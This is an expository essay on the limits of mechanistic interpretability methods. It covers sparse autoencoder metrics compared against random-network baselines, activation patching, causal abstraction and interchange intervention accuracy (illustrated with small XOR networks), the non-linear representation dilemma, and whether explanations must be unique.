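The standard measures barely distinguish SAEs whose directions were learned from those whose directions were not, and they may also fail to distinguish trained language models from untrained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random noise of the same mean and variance. In many settings, SAEs on these networks scored about as well as SAEs on the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when they fed the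 model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token.

The features of random networks can still reflect real structure in the text. Text is already sparse because any given word is rare, and a random network can pass that sparsity on. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, a difference the scores don't measure.

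The result also holds outside language. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) compared SAEs on a physics model with two controls, an untrained copy of the model and real activations with each coordinate shuffled separately. Standard quality measures didn't distinguish the real case from either control.

Shuffling destroys the covariances as well as the higher-order structure, so it can't show how much of an SAE's success depends on the latter. Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the activations would be a more specific test. If an SAE scored equally well on that data, its score would not be evidence that it had captured more than pairwise information.

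### Setting one variable

Higher moments and sparsity still describe activity that researchers only observe. Interventions change it. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average, while *activation patching* replaces it with its value from another input:

1. Run the network on one input and save the activation of interest.
2. Run the network on a second input, but put in the saved activation at the same place.
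3. Let the rest of the network continue as usual, and see how the output changes.

Suppose the two inputs are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If patching one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information about the country or the answer that the later layers use.

The chain, the fork and the reversed chain have identical correlations, but we can tell them apart by changing x or y. The following table shows how the other variables respond in each structure when we raise x or y by 2 and keep the noise the same.

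| Intervention | Chain (x to y to z) | Fork (y to x and z) | Reversed chain (z to y to x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x by 2 | y rises by 1, z by 0.5 | No change | No change |
| Raise y by 2 | z rises by 1 | x and z each rise by 1 | x rises by 1 |

Changing x identifies the chain but doesn't distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, whereas changing y distinguishes all three. A few well-chosen interventions can therefore narrow the choice of mechanism more than many poorly chosen ones.

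Statistics of activations are a weak substitute. To a first approximation, deleting an SAE feature changes an output score by minus the average of z·g, where z is the feature's activation and g is how fast the score rises with z. That average splits into two parts:

average of z·g = (average z)(average g) + Cov(z, g).

Suppose a feature is 4 on a quarter of the tokens, where g is −1, and 0 on the rest, where g is +1. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so their product is 0.5. Judged by that product alone, deleting the feature should lower the score. But the covariance is −1.5, so the total is −1, and deleting the feature raises the score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured both the product and the covariance in four models. The covariance was larger than the product in 17% to 52% of cases, and including it reversed the sign in 4% to 26%. The covariance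 is a pairwise quantity, like a susceptibility, but it pairs an activation with its effect, so it can't be computed from activations alone.

Like ablation, patching can miss a component that has a backup, and it can give later layers inputs they don't normally receive. It shows that an activation matters, but not what the activation represents.

### From one variable to an algorithm

Researchers test a complete explanation by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on the proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this comparison as a common way to express mechanistic claims.

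Consider a network that computes XOR with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

The network's answer is 1 if its output is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm is "A or B, and not both", with "A or B" stored in h₁ and "both" in h₂. If we run the network on (0, 1) but patch in h₂ from (1, 1), the algorithm's "A or B" stays true and "both" becomes true, so the answer should be 0. In the network, h₁ and h₂ equal 1, so the output is −1 and the answer is also 0. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, which is 100% here.

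Méloux and colleagues checked whether perfect accuracy singles out one explanation. Their search of a small XOR network, described at the start, found many sub-networks that worked on their own. They interpreted each one layer by layer, looking for ways to divide a unit's activations into 0 and 1 that made the unit a logic gate consistent with the gates before it.

That search involved no patching. For the interventional test, they began with an algorithm instead. Their rules allowed 56 logic formulas for XOR, and they tried two of them by hand in this network. They tested every way of assigning a formula's intermediate steps to groups of units and found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula. So the interventions did not establish which algorithm the network used, or where in the network it was.

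As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because this left the network less spare capacity. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

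The networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last few layers alone. Their criteria could also be stricter. A stricter version of causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for every unit or justify leaving it out, which interchange accuracy doesn't. That might eliminate many of the 159 alignments, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

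### What happens without a limit on the map

Méloux and colleagues assigned each step to particular units. Other researchers let a step occupy a direction that runs across many units, usually by rotating the activations before swapping parts of them. The definition of causal abstraction allows the map from activations to steps to take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions.

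One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then contain all the information in the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute any intermediate step from them, even if the network never does. Another assumption is that for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers produce it. After an intervention, the map can therefore supply an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

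Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on language models with random weights, which can't identify the indirect object of a sentence. They used nonlinear maps to align these models with a known algorithm for the task, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% because the maps themselves contained the algorithm.

The theorem does not hold for linear maps, but allowing only those assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. In one of their results, however, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as a Pythia model trained, so the complexity a map needs may be more informative than its final accuracy. Limiting complexity is still not enough to make an explanation unique, since the 159 alignments already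 used simple maps.

### Reading the weights

The weights show which units are connected, including through connections that the data never activate. They show whether a correlation between two units comes from a shared input, and they can reveal a backup mechanism that no single ablation would expose. In the XOR network above, the weights show that h₁ and h₂ receive the same inputs and don't influence each other.

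In a large model, a single weight rarely means anything by itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied transformers trained so that most weights are zero. It used a language model to write descriptions of single weights, then scored the descriptions on held-out text. In the sparse transformers, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between weights. In an ordinary pretrained model, barely half did, and the rest depended on which text was sampled. Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to interpret, but it produces a different network and doesn't explain the ordinary one.

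Even perfectly readable weights can be described in more than one way. One description of the XOR network is that h₁ counts the ones in the input, and the network subtracts 2 from the count when both inputs are 1. Another is that h₁ represents "A or B", and h₂ cancels it when both inputs are 1. Both descriptions fit every weight, all four inputs and every swap of activations between them. They differ over whether the distinction between h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2 is part of the algorithm. It is if the exact size of the output matters, because h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0 gives 2 instead of 1, but it isn't if only the final answer matters. The choice depends on the purpose of the explanation, which can't be read from the weights. Much of the argument over the Clock and the Pizza is about this kind of choice.

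The two descriptions here are compatible and differ only in how much detail they keep. But many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted assign different steps to the same units, so they cannot all be right in the same sense.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

A pragmatic view is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what a network will do and change it when necessary, even if a second explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an SAE whose features change with the seed can still be a good tool. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability, which aims at practical safety tasks, as a separate line of research from ambitious interpretability, which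 seeks a complete account.

An explanation can pass both tests and still misdescribe the network. Suppose unit a is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but has no outgoing connections. Unit b controls the output, but is 0 on every normal input. An analyst proposes that the network stores truth along the direction (1, 1). The position along this direction perfectly predicts whether a statement is true, and it also appears to control the output. If we take a false statement, with activations (−1, 0), and patch in a true statement's position along (1, 1), the activations become (0, 1). The output changes, but only because the patch activates b. On normal inputs, the network doesn't use whether a statement is true.

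Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over subspace patching. Critics pointed out that patching a subspace can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still predicted and controlled behaviour, as intended. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal resolves the dispute.

Stating the goal of an explanation narrows the choice of mechanism only if the goal includes the conditions under which the explanation has to work. For example, an explanation of the bracket networks that checked nesting would also have predicted the behavior of the ones that only counted, until the networks were given new strings. Several explanations can be good enough for steering a model on familiar inputs, but predicting what it will do in an untested situation requires knowing which of them will still hold there. Past predictions can't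 be used to choose between explanations that have so far predicted the same things.
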